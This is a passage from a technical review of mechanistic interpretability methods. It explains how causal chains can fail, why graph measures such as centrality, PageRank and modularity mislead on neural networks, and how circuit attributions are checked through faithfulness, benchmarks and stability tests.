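Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these results to an old problem in philosophy. In overdetermination, two rocks hit a bottle at the same time and each would have broken it alone, so the bottle still breaks if either one is removed. The max gate is an example. In preemption, one rock arrives first, so the other has no effect unless the first is removed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, though according to Ahmad and colleagues, some of these components were already active and working in the opposite direction.

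This distinction affects how researchers search for components. Under preemption, a researcher can ablate the components she has already found and look for new ones that now matter. Under overdetermination, no single ablation gives her a starting point. Mueller recommends also activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive, since either input to a max gate can switch on the output by itself. Researchers can also test small groups of components, as Kendiukhov did with features in the cell model Geneformer.

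Mueller also notes that no one had yet demonstrated full overdetermination in large language models. Components with similar roles usually each have a measurable effect, so ablating them one at a time may understate their effects without missing them entirely.

### Why effects do not always chain

Mueller illustrates a failed chain with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), the hiker ducks (B), and the hiker survives (C). He ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. We can express this as B = A and C = 1 − A(1 − B):

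| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boulder rolls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The boulder rolls, but prevent ducking | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a falling boulder (A) makes a hiker duck (B), and ducking lets the hiker survive (C). A has an effect of 1 on B, and B has an effect of 1 on C. Multiplying these effects gives 1 for the effect of A on C, but the true effect is zero. The product leaves out the danger that the boulder creates, which is what ducking avoids.

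Effects can fail to chain together even when only one route connects the components. Suppose B = A + 4 and C = min(B, 3). If A is 1, then B is 5 and C is 3. Ablating A by setting it to 0 lowers B to 4, and ablating B in the same way lowers C to 0. Chaining these two effects would give a route from A to C, but ablating A leaves C at 3 because B is still above the limit.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee a chain will hold. B must lie on every path from A to C, and A must be able to set B to every value B can take. The example meets the first condition but not the second, because switching A on or off can set B only to 5 or 4. Mueller thinks that neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, but that chains would hold if B were the entire residual stream. The claim about the residual stream seems too optimistic, because a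 single component can change the stream only in the directions it writes to, and later components may not read from those directions.

A measured effect map avoids the problem because A's row already includes A's effect on C. Attribution graphs are more vulnerable because they estimate long-range influence by multiplying edges, even though a feature's threshold can stop a change from spreading.

Keeping only components that affect the final output creates the opposite problem, because the search can miss earlier features that feed into those components. Mueller re-examined a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. The original search, which started from the output, found a feature for "next in sequence" but nothing leading into it. When Mueller made that feature the target, the search found earlier features for particular numbers, then number lists, then increasing sequences.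 It also found features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the test prompts more than how the model counts. Intermediate targets can reveal how a feature arises, but they add more components to check.

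## What goes wrong when standard graph measures are applied to directed, weighted networks?

Network science has standard measures for ranking a graph's nodes and dividing it into groups, and interpretability researchers can apply them to a model's weights, an attribution graph or an effect map. *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* (2020) explains that a centrality measure ranks nodes by their importance to some process on the network or to some feature of its structure. If signals in a neural network don't behave like that process, a high score can make a node look like the source of many later changes when it isn't.

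### Degree, strength and cancelling signs

A node's degree is its number of edges. In a transformer, degree depends only on the node's position, not on what the model has learned. In the earlier 32-layer example, the first of the 64 modules has 63 outgoing edges and the last has none.

A node's strength is the sum of its edges' weights, used in place of the number of edges. *The architecture of complex weighted networks* calls strength a natural measure of importance, since an airport's strength is the traffic that passes through it. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) applies the measure to neurons by adding up their incoming and outgoing weights. Unlike passenger numbers, these weights can be negative, so they can cancel out in the sum.

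Suppose a network has an input u and three other units, a = 2u, b = u and y = a − 2b. The path from u to y through a contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the path through b contributes 1 × −2 = −2, so the net effect of u on y is zero. If we use the absolute values of the weights, as in the influence matrix of an attribution graph, u has 100% of the influence on y because every path to y starts at u. The table gives the strengths of the four units, excluding biases.

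| | u | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength with signs | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Strength with absolute values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neither row shows that changing u leaves y the same. The 100% figure is still useful because it indicates that blocking one of the two paths would expose the effect of the other.

One remedy is to treat positive and negative edges separately, as *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) does for strength in brain networks, but this works only for single edges, not for paths. In the example, the path through b has one positive and one negative edge, so neither the positive graph nor the negative graph contains it. Classifying whole paths by sign is better. The signed total from u to y is 0 and the absolute total is 4, so the positive paths add up to (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and the negative paths to (4 − 0)/2 = 2 in absolute value.

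### Rescaling a unit without changing the network

Strength also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a ReLU unit computes h = max(0, 2x) and the output is y = 3h. If we multiply the unit's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, then h = max(0, 20x) and y = 0.3h. In both versions, y equals 6x when x is positive and zero otherwise, but the unit's strength rises from 2 + 3 = 5 to 20 + 0.3 = 20.3.

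In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for any positive scaling factor. When they trained networks to have more separable groups of neurons, training could have improved the score just by rescaling weights. So after every training step, they rescaled each hidden neuron's input weights to a fixed overall size and adjusted its output weights to compensate.

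Many current language models have no ReLU units but allow the same change. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which is linear in the input. Multiplying the linear term's weights by 10 and dividing the neuron's output weights by 10 does not change the model's outputs.

Rankings based on measured effects avoid the problem. Ablating h changes y by the same amount in both versions. The activation of h times its output weight is also the same, since at x = 1 it is 2 × 3 = 6 in the first version and 20 × 0.3 = 6 in the second. If the effect is measured on h instead, the change in h is ten times as large in the second version, but dividing by h's standard deviation in each version removes the difference.

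### Eigenvector and Katz centrality

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if it is connected to other nodes with high scores. *How important is the seizure onset zone for seizure dynamics?* (2014) defines the scores as the entries of the vector v in

A v = λ v

where A is the matrix of edge weights and λ is its dominant eigenvalue.

Every eigenvalue of a feed-forward network's adjacency matrix A is zero. Aᵏ contains the k-step paths, and a network with n nodes and no loops has no n-step path, so Aⁿ = 0. If A v = λ v for a nonzero v, then λⁿ v = Aⁿ v = 0, so λ must be zero.

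This leaves A v = 0. If A has a row for each target, and all weights and scores are non-negative, every node with an outgoing edge must score zero, so all the importance goes to the final outputs. Reversing the edges gives it all to the inputs instead.

Software often finds v by starting with equal scores and repeatedly multiplying them by A. With absolute weights, the scores of u, a, b and y in the example go from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 1, 3), then to (0, 0, 0, 4), and then to all zeros.

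Katz centrality avoids this breakdown by adding up paths of every length, with a discount α for each step:

αA + α²A² + α³A³ + …

The sum is finite for any α in a feed-forward network, but in a graph with loops it is finite only if α is small enough. With α = 1 and normalised absolute weights, the feed-forward sum is the influence matrix.

A finite score can still reflect little more than a module's position in the network. If all 2,016 arrows between the 64 modules have a weight of 1 and α = 1, a module with m modules after it scores 2ᵐ − 1, so each module scores about twice as high as the next. With α = 0.1, the first module still scores about 20 times as high as the 32nd. There is also little reason to discount longer paths in a neural network, since the edge weights already describe how much each step strengthens or weakens the signal.

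### PageRank

PageRank follows an imaginary walker who chooses each outgoing edge with a probability proportional to its weight and sometimes jumps to a random node. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. In a feed-forward network, the walker can only move to later layers between jumps, so nodes in late layers get high scores.

If every arrow between the same 64 modules has equal weight, and the walker jumps 15% of the time and whenever it reaches the last module, the last module scores about 36 times as much as the first. Reversing the arrows reverses this ratio, and neither result reflects what the model has learned.

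PageRank also divides a node's score among its outgoing edges, so adding targets reduces what each one receives. In a transformer, every later module can read a component's full output from the residual stream. PageRank is therefore poorly suited to tracing one source to many targets.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses PageRank, along with degree, density and longest path, to describe attribution graphs of models that answer questions from retrieved documents. These measures may help tell failures from successes even if a node with a high PageRank isn't a cause of the answer. The paper also compresses the graph's edge features with tanh, which would make weights of 3 and 30 nearly equal, at 0.995 and almost exactly 1.

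### Betweenness

A node's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. If we ignore weights, the shortest path between any two modules of a transformer is the direct arrow between them. No shortest path passes through a third module, so every module has a betweenness of zero.

Using weights requires a rule that turns strength into distance. *On the Brain Networks of Complex Problem Solving* (2018) uses the inverse of the weight, so strong connections count as short. Suppose the direct edge from s to t has weight 0.5, and the edges from s to m and from m to t each have weight 0.8. The direct path has length 1/0.5 = 2, and the path through m has length 1/0.8 + 1/0.8 = 2.5. The direct path is shorter, so m gets no credit.

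In a linear network, however, a path's effect is the product of its weights. The path through m has an effect of 0.64, larger than the direct effect of 0.5. If we use the negative logarithm of each weight as its length, the path through m becomes the shortest, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying weights. But the choice then depends on the overall scale of the weights. If we halve all three, the direct path has an effect of 0.25 and the path through m has an effect of 0.16, so the direct path becomes the shortest. Weights above 1 also get negative lengths, and negative weights have no logarithm.

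A neural network sends its signal along all paths at once rather than one best path, and these paths may reinforce or cancel each other. This is the main problem with distance-based measures, and no choice of distance removes it.

### Modularity in a layered network

Modularity measures how much more edge weight lies within groups of nodes than we would expect by chance. *A Path Already Walked*, a proposal for applying methods from brain-network research to transformers, gives the standard formula for an undirected graph. Without its optional resolution parameter, the formula is

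Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

where the sum covers pairs of nodes in the same group, kᵢ is the strength of node i, and m is the total edge weight. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight expected if connections formed at random. This comparison lets any node connect to any other, including two neurons in the same layer.

That allowance creates apparent groups where there are none. An MLP with four equally wide layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer with equal weight, has no specialised groups. But if we put the first two layers in one group and the last two in another, two-thirds of the edge weight lies within groups, compared with an expected half, so Q is about 0.17. With ten layers split in the middle, Q is about 0.39.

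### What an undirected graph loses

Standard modularity and the clustering method used by Filan and colleagues both ignore direction, which can make a source look the same as an output. In the earlier example, removing both signs and directions leaves a ring with weights of 2 between u and a, 1 between a and y, 2 between y and b, and 1 between b and u. Swapping u with y and a with b gives the same ring, so no measure on this graph can distinguish u from y, even though u changes both a and b in the original network and y changes nothing.

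Filan and colleagues connected neurons in neighbouring layers with edges equal to the absolute values of their weights. For convolutional networks, or CNNs, which are common in image processing, they treated each channel as a neuron. They then used spectral clustering, which groups nodes using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, and measured the result by its n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total strength of the group's nodes)

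A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. To test whether the separation came from the arrangement of the weights, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network. They repeated this 50 times for most networks and 100 times for those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The other networks in the table learned to classify small images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

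| Network | N-cut | Average after shuffling | Comparison with shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 below all 50 |
| MLP, MNIST, L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 below all 50 |
| Small CNN, MNIST, pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 below all 50 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 below all 50 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | Below at least 99 of 100 |
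| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | Below at least 99 of 100 |

Pruning removes small weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero during training. MLPs trained on MNIST or clothing images without such penalties always had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, but this did not hold for all networks.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. With 12 groups, this average was 70% for the MLP in the first row and 77% for its shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

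For ResNet-50, the n-cut was only about 1.4% below the shuffled average, though the difference was statistically clear because the shuffles varied so little. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues) describes networks up to ImageNet scale as often highly clusterable, which overstates the ResNet-50 result.

Pruning might have produced the groups in the MLPs by its choice of which weights to remove, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the weights that remained. The networks they examined were still more clusterable than these shuffles, though the pattern of remaining connections explained part of the effect. Networks that failed to learn random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles, but all ten networks that memorised a smaller random dataset, trained without dropout, were more clusterable than theirs. When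 divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, most or all of the pruned MLPs were more clusterable than every shuffle, but none were when divided into two.

### Do the groups have distinct functions?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters matter by removing them. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many parts were more important than the random groups. But removing a typical part did less damage than removing a random group in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and more in VGG-16.

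The clusters were also no more specialised for particular image classes than random groups. A single image could often strongly activate all the neurons in a cluster, which suggests that they respond to related features. Hod and colleagues describe the method as a way to find groups worth studying, since it doesn't show what a group does or how groups affect each other.

A test on language models shows that matching a control group by layer can be hard. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effects of ablating communities of attention heads involved in induction, the copying behaviour described earlier. In Pythia-2.8B, one community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of the measured effect. Ablating an equally large random group of other heads removed only 2.9%.

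A control group with the same number of heads in each layer removed 90.5%. But 222 of its heads also belonged to the community. The overlap arose because the community included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, leaving too few others for a separate control. The test therefore can't separate the effect of belonging to the community from the effect of being in those layers.

In GPT-2 large, ablating a community of 184 heads removed 108.5% of the effect but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 120. The damage was far too broad to show that the community specialises in induction.

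### Controllability

Controllability, which comes from engineering, asks whether signals sent into a few driver nodes can move a whole system to any chosen state. This resembles the search for a few sources of many changes. The standard theory assumes a linear system whose nodes update together at each time step:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B s(t)

Here x lists the nodes' values, s contains the control signals, and B specifies which nodes receive them.

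In the example with cancelling paths, driving u can change a and b only in the ratio 2 to 1 and cannot change y. Structural controllability, one version of the theory, uses only the pattern of edges and assumes that their weights do not cancel, so it would wrongly predict that u can change y.

The time steps cause another problem. Suppose u affects y directly with a weight of 2, and also through one other unit with a total weight of −2. A model's forward pass computes each component only once, so the two effects cancel and y doesn't change. In the control system, the direct effect arrives after one step and the indirect effect after two, so they don't cancel. The controllability Gramian, a matrix used to measure how strongly inputs move a system, adds their squares and gives y a value of 4 + 4 = 8, which has no counterpart in the model.

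Real networks are nonlinear, so *A Path Already Walked* recommends stating where the linear approximation applies and checking whether the proposed driver nodes change behaviour. It also notes that controllability measures have known problems in brain research.

### Interference weights

Even a correct graph of a model's weights may contain strong edges that do nothing useful. Models store more features than their residual streams have dimensions, so unrelated features have to share directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) studies connections that arise from this sharing and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

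One study expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, which directly connect tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", as if to complete a word. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights by effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions over many texts. Helpfulness is the increase in the model's loss after removing the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

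Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes across the model. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But effectiveness did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones in the middle of the range.

The model also had a real case of cancelling paths. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so their sum is almost constant. A ranking by strength would put the positions first, although the feature depends mainly on the current token and the surrounding code.

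Removing interference still left many edges in the graph. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million connections, more than the original model has parameters. They suspect that better features would give a sparser graph, but they tested only a very small model, and calculating these scores for large models would take a lot of compute.

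### Edges between groups

An ordinary edge connects two nodes, so it cannot represent an effect that appears only when several components change together. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses directed simplicial complexes, which extend a graph with ordered groups of three or more nodes. In a group of three neurons, the method suppresses the first two together and tests the response of the third.

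The method switches off the chosen neurons by changing the network's input rather than setting their activations to zero, which keeps the network in states it can reach by itself. But changing the input can also alter neurons that come before the suppressed ones. Some of the resulting edges therefore run from later neurons to earlier ones. These edges show that the two neurons vary together when the input changes, not that one affects the other downstream.

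Bleher tested the method on small MLPs that decide which quarter of a plane a point lies in. He compared its edges with those selected by ACDC, edge attribution patching and versions of integrated gradients. Only a third to half of the edges found by the new method could appear in both graphs. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the other method kept all of these.

The larger groups are harder to interpret. Networks with random weights produced complexes about as large as those in trained networks, so a large complex doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The method also checks only whether suppressing a group has an effect. It doesn't compare that effect with those of suppressing each neuron alone, so it doesn't establish that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. It can miss such an interaction too, because it tests a group only if it has already found edges between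 the group's members, and the two inputs to an AND gate may have no edge between them. The number of possible groups of three in a network of N neurons grows in proportion to N³, which makes the method hard to apply to large networks.

### Declaring the graph and its null model

*A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, proposes that researchers specify how they built a graph before they report any measure of it. The paper includes no experiments on transformers, but its requirements address many of the problems above. The table shows one way to meet them for a graph of attention heads.

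| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Nodes | All attention heads |
| Edges | Total effect of ablating one head on each later head's output |
| Signs | Signed and absolute totals reported separately |
| Threshold | Several thresholds, chosen in advance |
| Prompts | A fixed set, with others kept for testing |
| Null model | Shuffled effects that preserve the order of the layers |

A null model shows what a measure would return if the feature of interest were absent. *The architecture of complex weighted networks* compares real networks with versions whose weights have been randomly reassigned among the existing edges. In a neural network, this would mix strong effects from one layer with weak effects from another, so a head could look unusual only because effects in its layer are unusually strong or weak.

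Shuffling effects only between heads in the same pair of layers avoids this. Suppose each of a layer's 10 heads could affect 100 units in one later layer. If 380 of the 1,000 effects pass the threshold, a head reaches 38 units on average. Shuffling gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 units, so a reach of 40 is ordinary, but 60 is far outside the expected range.

The null model can still be too narrow. If 20 of the 100 units respond to nearly the same thing, a head that affects one of them will probably affect them all. Shuffling breaks up this group, so a large reach seems rarer than it is. Researchers could reduce the problem by combining similar units or shuffling them together.

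The proposal would also lose information by converting effects to non-negative edge weights, which hides cancellation between positive and negative effects unless researchers keep the signs elsewhere. Its gradient-based alternative squares the derivatives, so rescaling the ReLU unit above would multiply the incoming edge by 100 without changing the function.

The proposed first experiment is to build a graph of attention heads from patching effects and test whether its structure predicts the results of held-out patches. The claim would fail if the graph measure did not differ from its null model, or if it predicted no better than a simple count of components.

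## How can a proposed attribution be checked?

The components that score highest in an effect map or attribution graph are only candidate causes of a behaviour. Researchers test them by intervening on all of them together. They can also test the selection method by trying it on a model whose circuit they already know, or by repeating the analysis with different prompts and settings.

### Necessity, sufficiency and related criteria

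Let M be the model's average score on a task, such as a logit difference, and let S be the proposed set of components. Barez and colleagues define two scores:

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(nothing ablated)

sufficiency = M(everything outside S ablated) / M(nothing ablated)

A necessity of 1 means the task score falls to zero without S. A sufficiency of 1 means S alone reproduces the whole score. Both values need to be compared with those for random sets of the same size, because ablating enough components will break almost any behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

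Faithfulness is often a version of sufficiency that subtracts whatever score remains after ablating every component:

faithfulness = [M(circuit alone) − M(all ablated)] / [M(nothing ablated) − M(all ablated)]

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 2.5 and the fully ablated model 1, sufficiency is about 63% but faithfulness is 50%. As with the name circuit, the score also includes interactions with components outside the circuit.

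A faithful circuit can still leave out backup components. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the name circuit for completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. A circuit is complete if the results match no matter which of its components researchers remove. It is minimal if every component matters, at least after some others are removed. Barez and colleagues instead use "completeness" to mean how much of a behaviour the components explain.

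Suppose a network has four units, u, v, w and z, all equal to 1. Its output is Y = w × max(u, v), which does not depend on z. Ablating a unit sets it to 0.

| Circuit | Necessary | Sufficient | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | Yes | No | No | No |
| u, w | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| u, v, w | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| u, v, w, z | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit of u and w outputs 1 by itself, and ablating both units lowers Y to 0, so it passes the tests of sufficiency and necessity. But the circuit outputs 0 when u is removed, while the full network still outputs 1 because v remains. A researcher who relied on the circuit would wrongly expect ablating u to stop the behaviour. The circuit containing only w outputs 0 whether or not w is active, so it also fails the minimality test.

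Fully checking completeness requires testing every subset of the circuit. Even the name circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so researchers can test only a sample.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

Faithfulness also depends on the researcher's threshold for including a component. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures faithfulness with ten different proportions of the model's edges included, from 0.1% to all of them. It summarises the resulting curve by the area under it, called the performance ratio, and the area between it and a faithfulness of 1, called the model distance.

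The two scores can rank circuits differently. If a circuit leaves out heads that push against the correct answer, its faithfulness might be 1.5. That raises the performance ratio but also increases the model distance, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. The distance is more useful for tracing causes, because components that oppose a behaviour are part of its explanation.

### Models with known circuits

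A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without containing the components the model uses. To test for this, researchers need a model with a known circuit. The compiled Tracr models described earlier are one option, although most lack the interactions that complicate tests on trained models.

InterpBench instead uses models trained to implement a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for the name task. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, where 0.5 is chance. Trained weights are more realistic than compiled ones, but a person still designed the circuit. A model trained without a prescribed circuit might spread the task over many more components.

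The next table compares AUROC on this model with the model distance on ordinary models. EAP is edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients, computed either between the two inputs or between the two sets of activations.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B: distance |
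|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Exact edge patching had the lowest distance on GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Too few examples would add noise, but noise alone should push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. EAP with mean ablation scored well on the known circuit but poorly on GPT-2 small. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other.

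Later methods have improved the scores on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams that competed on the benchmark. One team averaged the edge scores of four methods and got a distance of 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier method. Its performance ratio for names in GPT-2 small was 2.43, so its circuits favored the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did.

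Another team discarded edges whose effects changed sign when it resampled the training prompts. This gave a distance of 0.01 for names in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP had reached 0.09. Arad and colleagues list no scores on known circuits for the new methods, so these gains don't show that the methods find the right edges more often.

### Repeating the analysis with other data and settings

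If a method is reliable, a second researcher who uses slightly different prompts should find nearly the same circuit. A common measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 89 edges have an index of about 0.8.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

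| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the original prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is well below that. Part of the variation comes from the model rather than the estimates. When they measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

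Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, a circuit for the name task had an overlap index of only 0.071 with the median circuit. But these circuits were small, with nine and six edges, and they shared one edge. The nine-edge circuit also disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. The test shows that the choice of settings matters, but not that two good circuits would differ as much.

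In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once on the name task in GPT-2 small, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Differences in circuit size explain part of this low overlap. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and a 10-edge circuit cannot score above 0.02 against one with 500 edges, even if the larger circuit contains all of it.

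The circuits also differed in where they located the behaviour. Early layers dominated 48% of them and late layers 44%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed in whether early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% of pairs of random circuits. So the searches found real structure, but two competent researchers could still reach opposite conclusions. The choice of evaluation metric affected these conclusions most, while the random choice of prompts had almost no effect.

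Methods can reduce some of this instability by leaving borderline cases undecided. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random parts of the dataset and includes a component only if it appears often enough. Forty runs with different random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet classes gave a mean overlap of 0.973. That is much higher than the figures for EAP-IG, but only the seeds varied between runs, not the method or the metric. Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a method that always selected the last layer would be perfectly stable.

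### Thresholds in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have the same problem with thresholds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned one graph at three settings. The smallest version had 625 edges and retained 78% of the influence on the output, and the largest had 25,478 edges and retained 93%. Parekh proposes keeping only the edges that appear at every setting, which gave a "consensus" of 625 edges.

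In this example, the consensus is the smallest graph, because it can contain only that graph's edges and has the same number of them. The comparison therefore provides no independent support for those edges, although they retained more influence than the largest graph's 625 most influential edges, which retained 73%.

A patching test gives better evidence. Parekh zeroed the activations at a random half of all pairs of layer and token position, then restored some of them from the clean run. Restoring the positions of consensus nodes recovered more of the correct answer's logit than restoring other positions with the same mix of layers and position types (p = 0.0004).

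Parekh describes the choice of feature dictionary as another source of uncertainty, but builds each consensus from a single attribution run, so the dictionary stays fixed. Different transcoders can give graphs of different shapes, as the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features showed. Features from two dictionaries also do not automatically correspond, so a researcher has to match them, for instance by the similarity of their directions, before comparing edges.

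### When the circuit itself changes with the input

Some disagreement between prompts may reflect real differences in what the model does. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, Sun measured how much every edge in Gemma-2-2B mattered, and compared the rankings between types. With a rank correlation threshold of 0.6, the types formed about five groups, such as problems whose operands have equal lengths and problems whose first operand is longer. With a threshold of 0.4 they formed a single group, so all the types rely partly on the same components.

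Accuracy differed between the groups. Addition gives the same answer in either order, but swapping the lengths of the two operands sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. A circuit averaged over all 64 types would hide these differences. Sun shows that the differences in circuits and accuracy occur together, but not that one causes the other.

Influence can also shift even if a question's meaning stays the same. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word to questions, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, and built attribution graphs for three small models. They called the quarter of nodes whose activations varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". The table gives the average absolute change after adding a word.

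| Nodes | Change in activation | Change in influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 41.20% | 40.10% |
| Random | 121.85% | 44.63% |
| Variant | 202.49% | 49.15% |

The order in the activation column follows from how Shimgekar and colleagues chose the groups. The influence column is more informative, and the groups barely differ in it. Even the nodes with the steadiest activations changed in influence by about 40%. Stable activation is therefore a poor guide to stable influence, and a ranking from one prompt may change after a trivial rewording.

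### Controls for one-to-many claims

All these studies score components by their effect on one output or task. A claim that one component changes thousands of later units needs further checks, and some standard criteria don't suit it. For instance, the specificity score of Barez and colleagues divides a component's effect on one behaviour by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. A component with equal effects on ten behaviours would score only 0.1 on each, so the score penalises the kind of broad effect being claimed.

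A component may affect many units just because its output is large. Suppose ablating one head changes the residual stream by a vector of length 10, while ablating a typical head changes it by a vector of length 2. To separate the effect of the change's size from that of its direction, a researcher can add other vectors of length 10 at the same layer and position and count the units each one affects. Random directions are a weak control because later layers may barely respond to them, so a stricter test uses the changes produced by ablating other heads, rescaled to length 10.

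Several of the studies include random controls, but the components under test could still have larger activations than these controls, which are matched on other properties. Mahale, like Mueller and colleagues, compares circuits with random ones of the same size, and Parekh also matches layers and position types.

Running more tests also tends to produce more false positives. Testing each of 1,000 heads for an effect on each of 50,000 later features takes 50 million tests. Even if no head had any consistent effect, about 2.5 million of these would be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below one in a billion. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts.

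Testing each head's reach as a whole requires only 1,000 tests. For each head, the researcher can choose prompts at random, flip the signs of all the changes the head causes on them, and recount the units that pass the threshold. If the head has no consistent effect, the real count should be similar to the recounts. Flipping all the changes on a prompt together preserves the correlations between units, so similar units don't count as independent evidence. With 20 prompts, the smallest possible p-value is about two in a million, which is low enough for 1,000 tests but not for 50 million. None of the studies in this section tests effects on this scale.

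Selecting the head with the largest measured reach creates another bias. Suppose 1,000 heads each truly reach 38 units, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 4.6. The highest measured reach will typically be about 53, but the same head should average 38 on new prompts. Researchers should therefore choose the sources on one set of prompts and measure their reach on another. MIB takes a similar approach by scoring submissions on private test prompts, which for the name task contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

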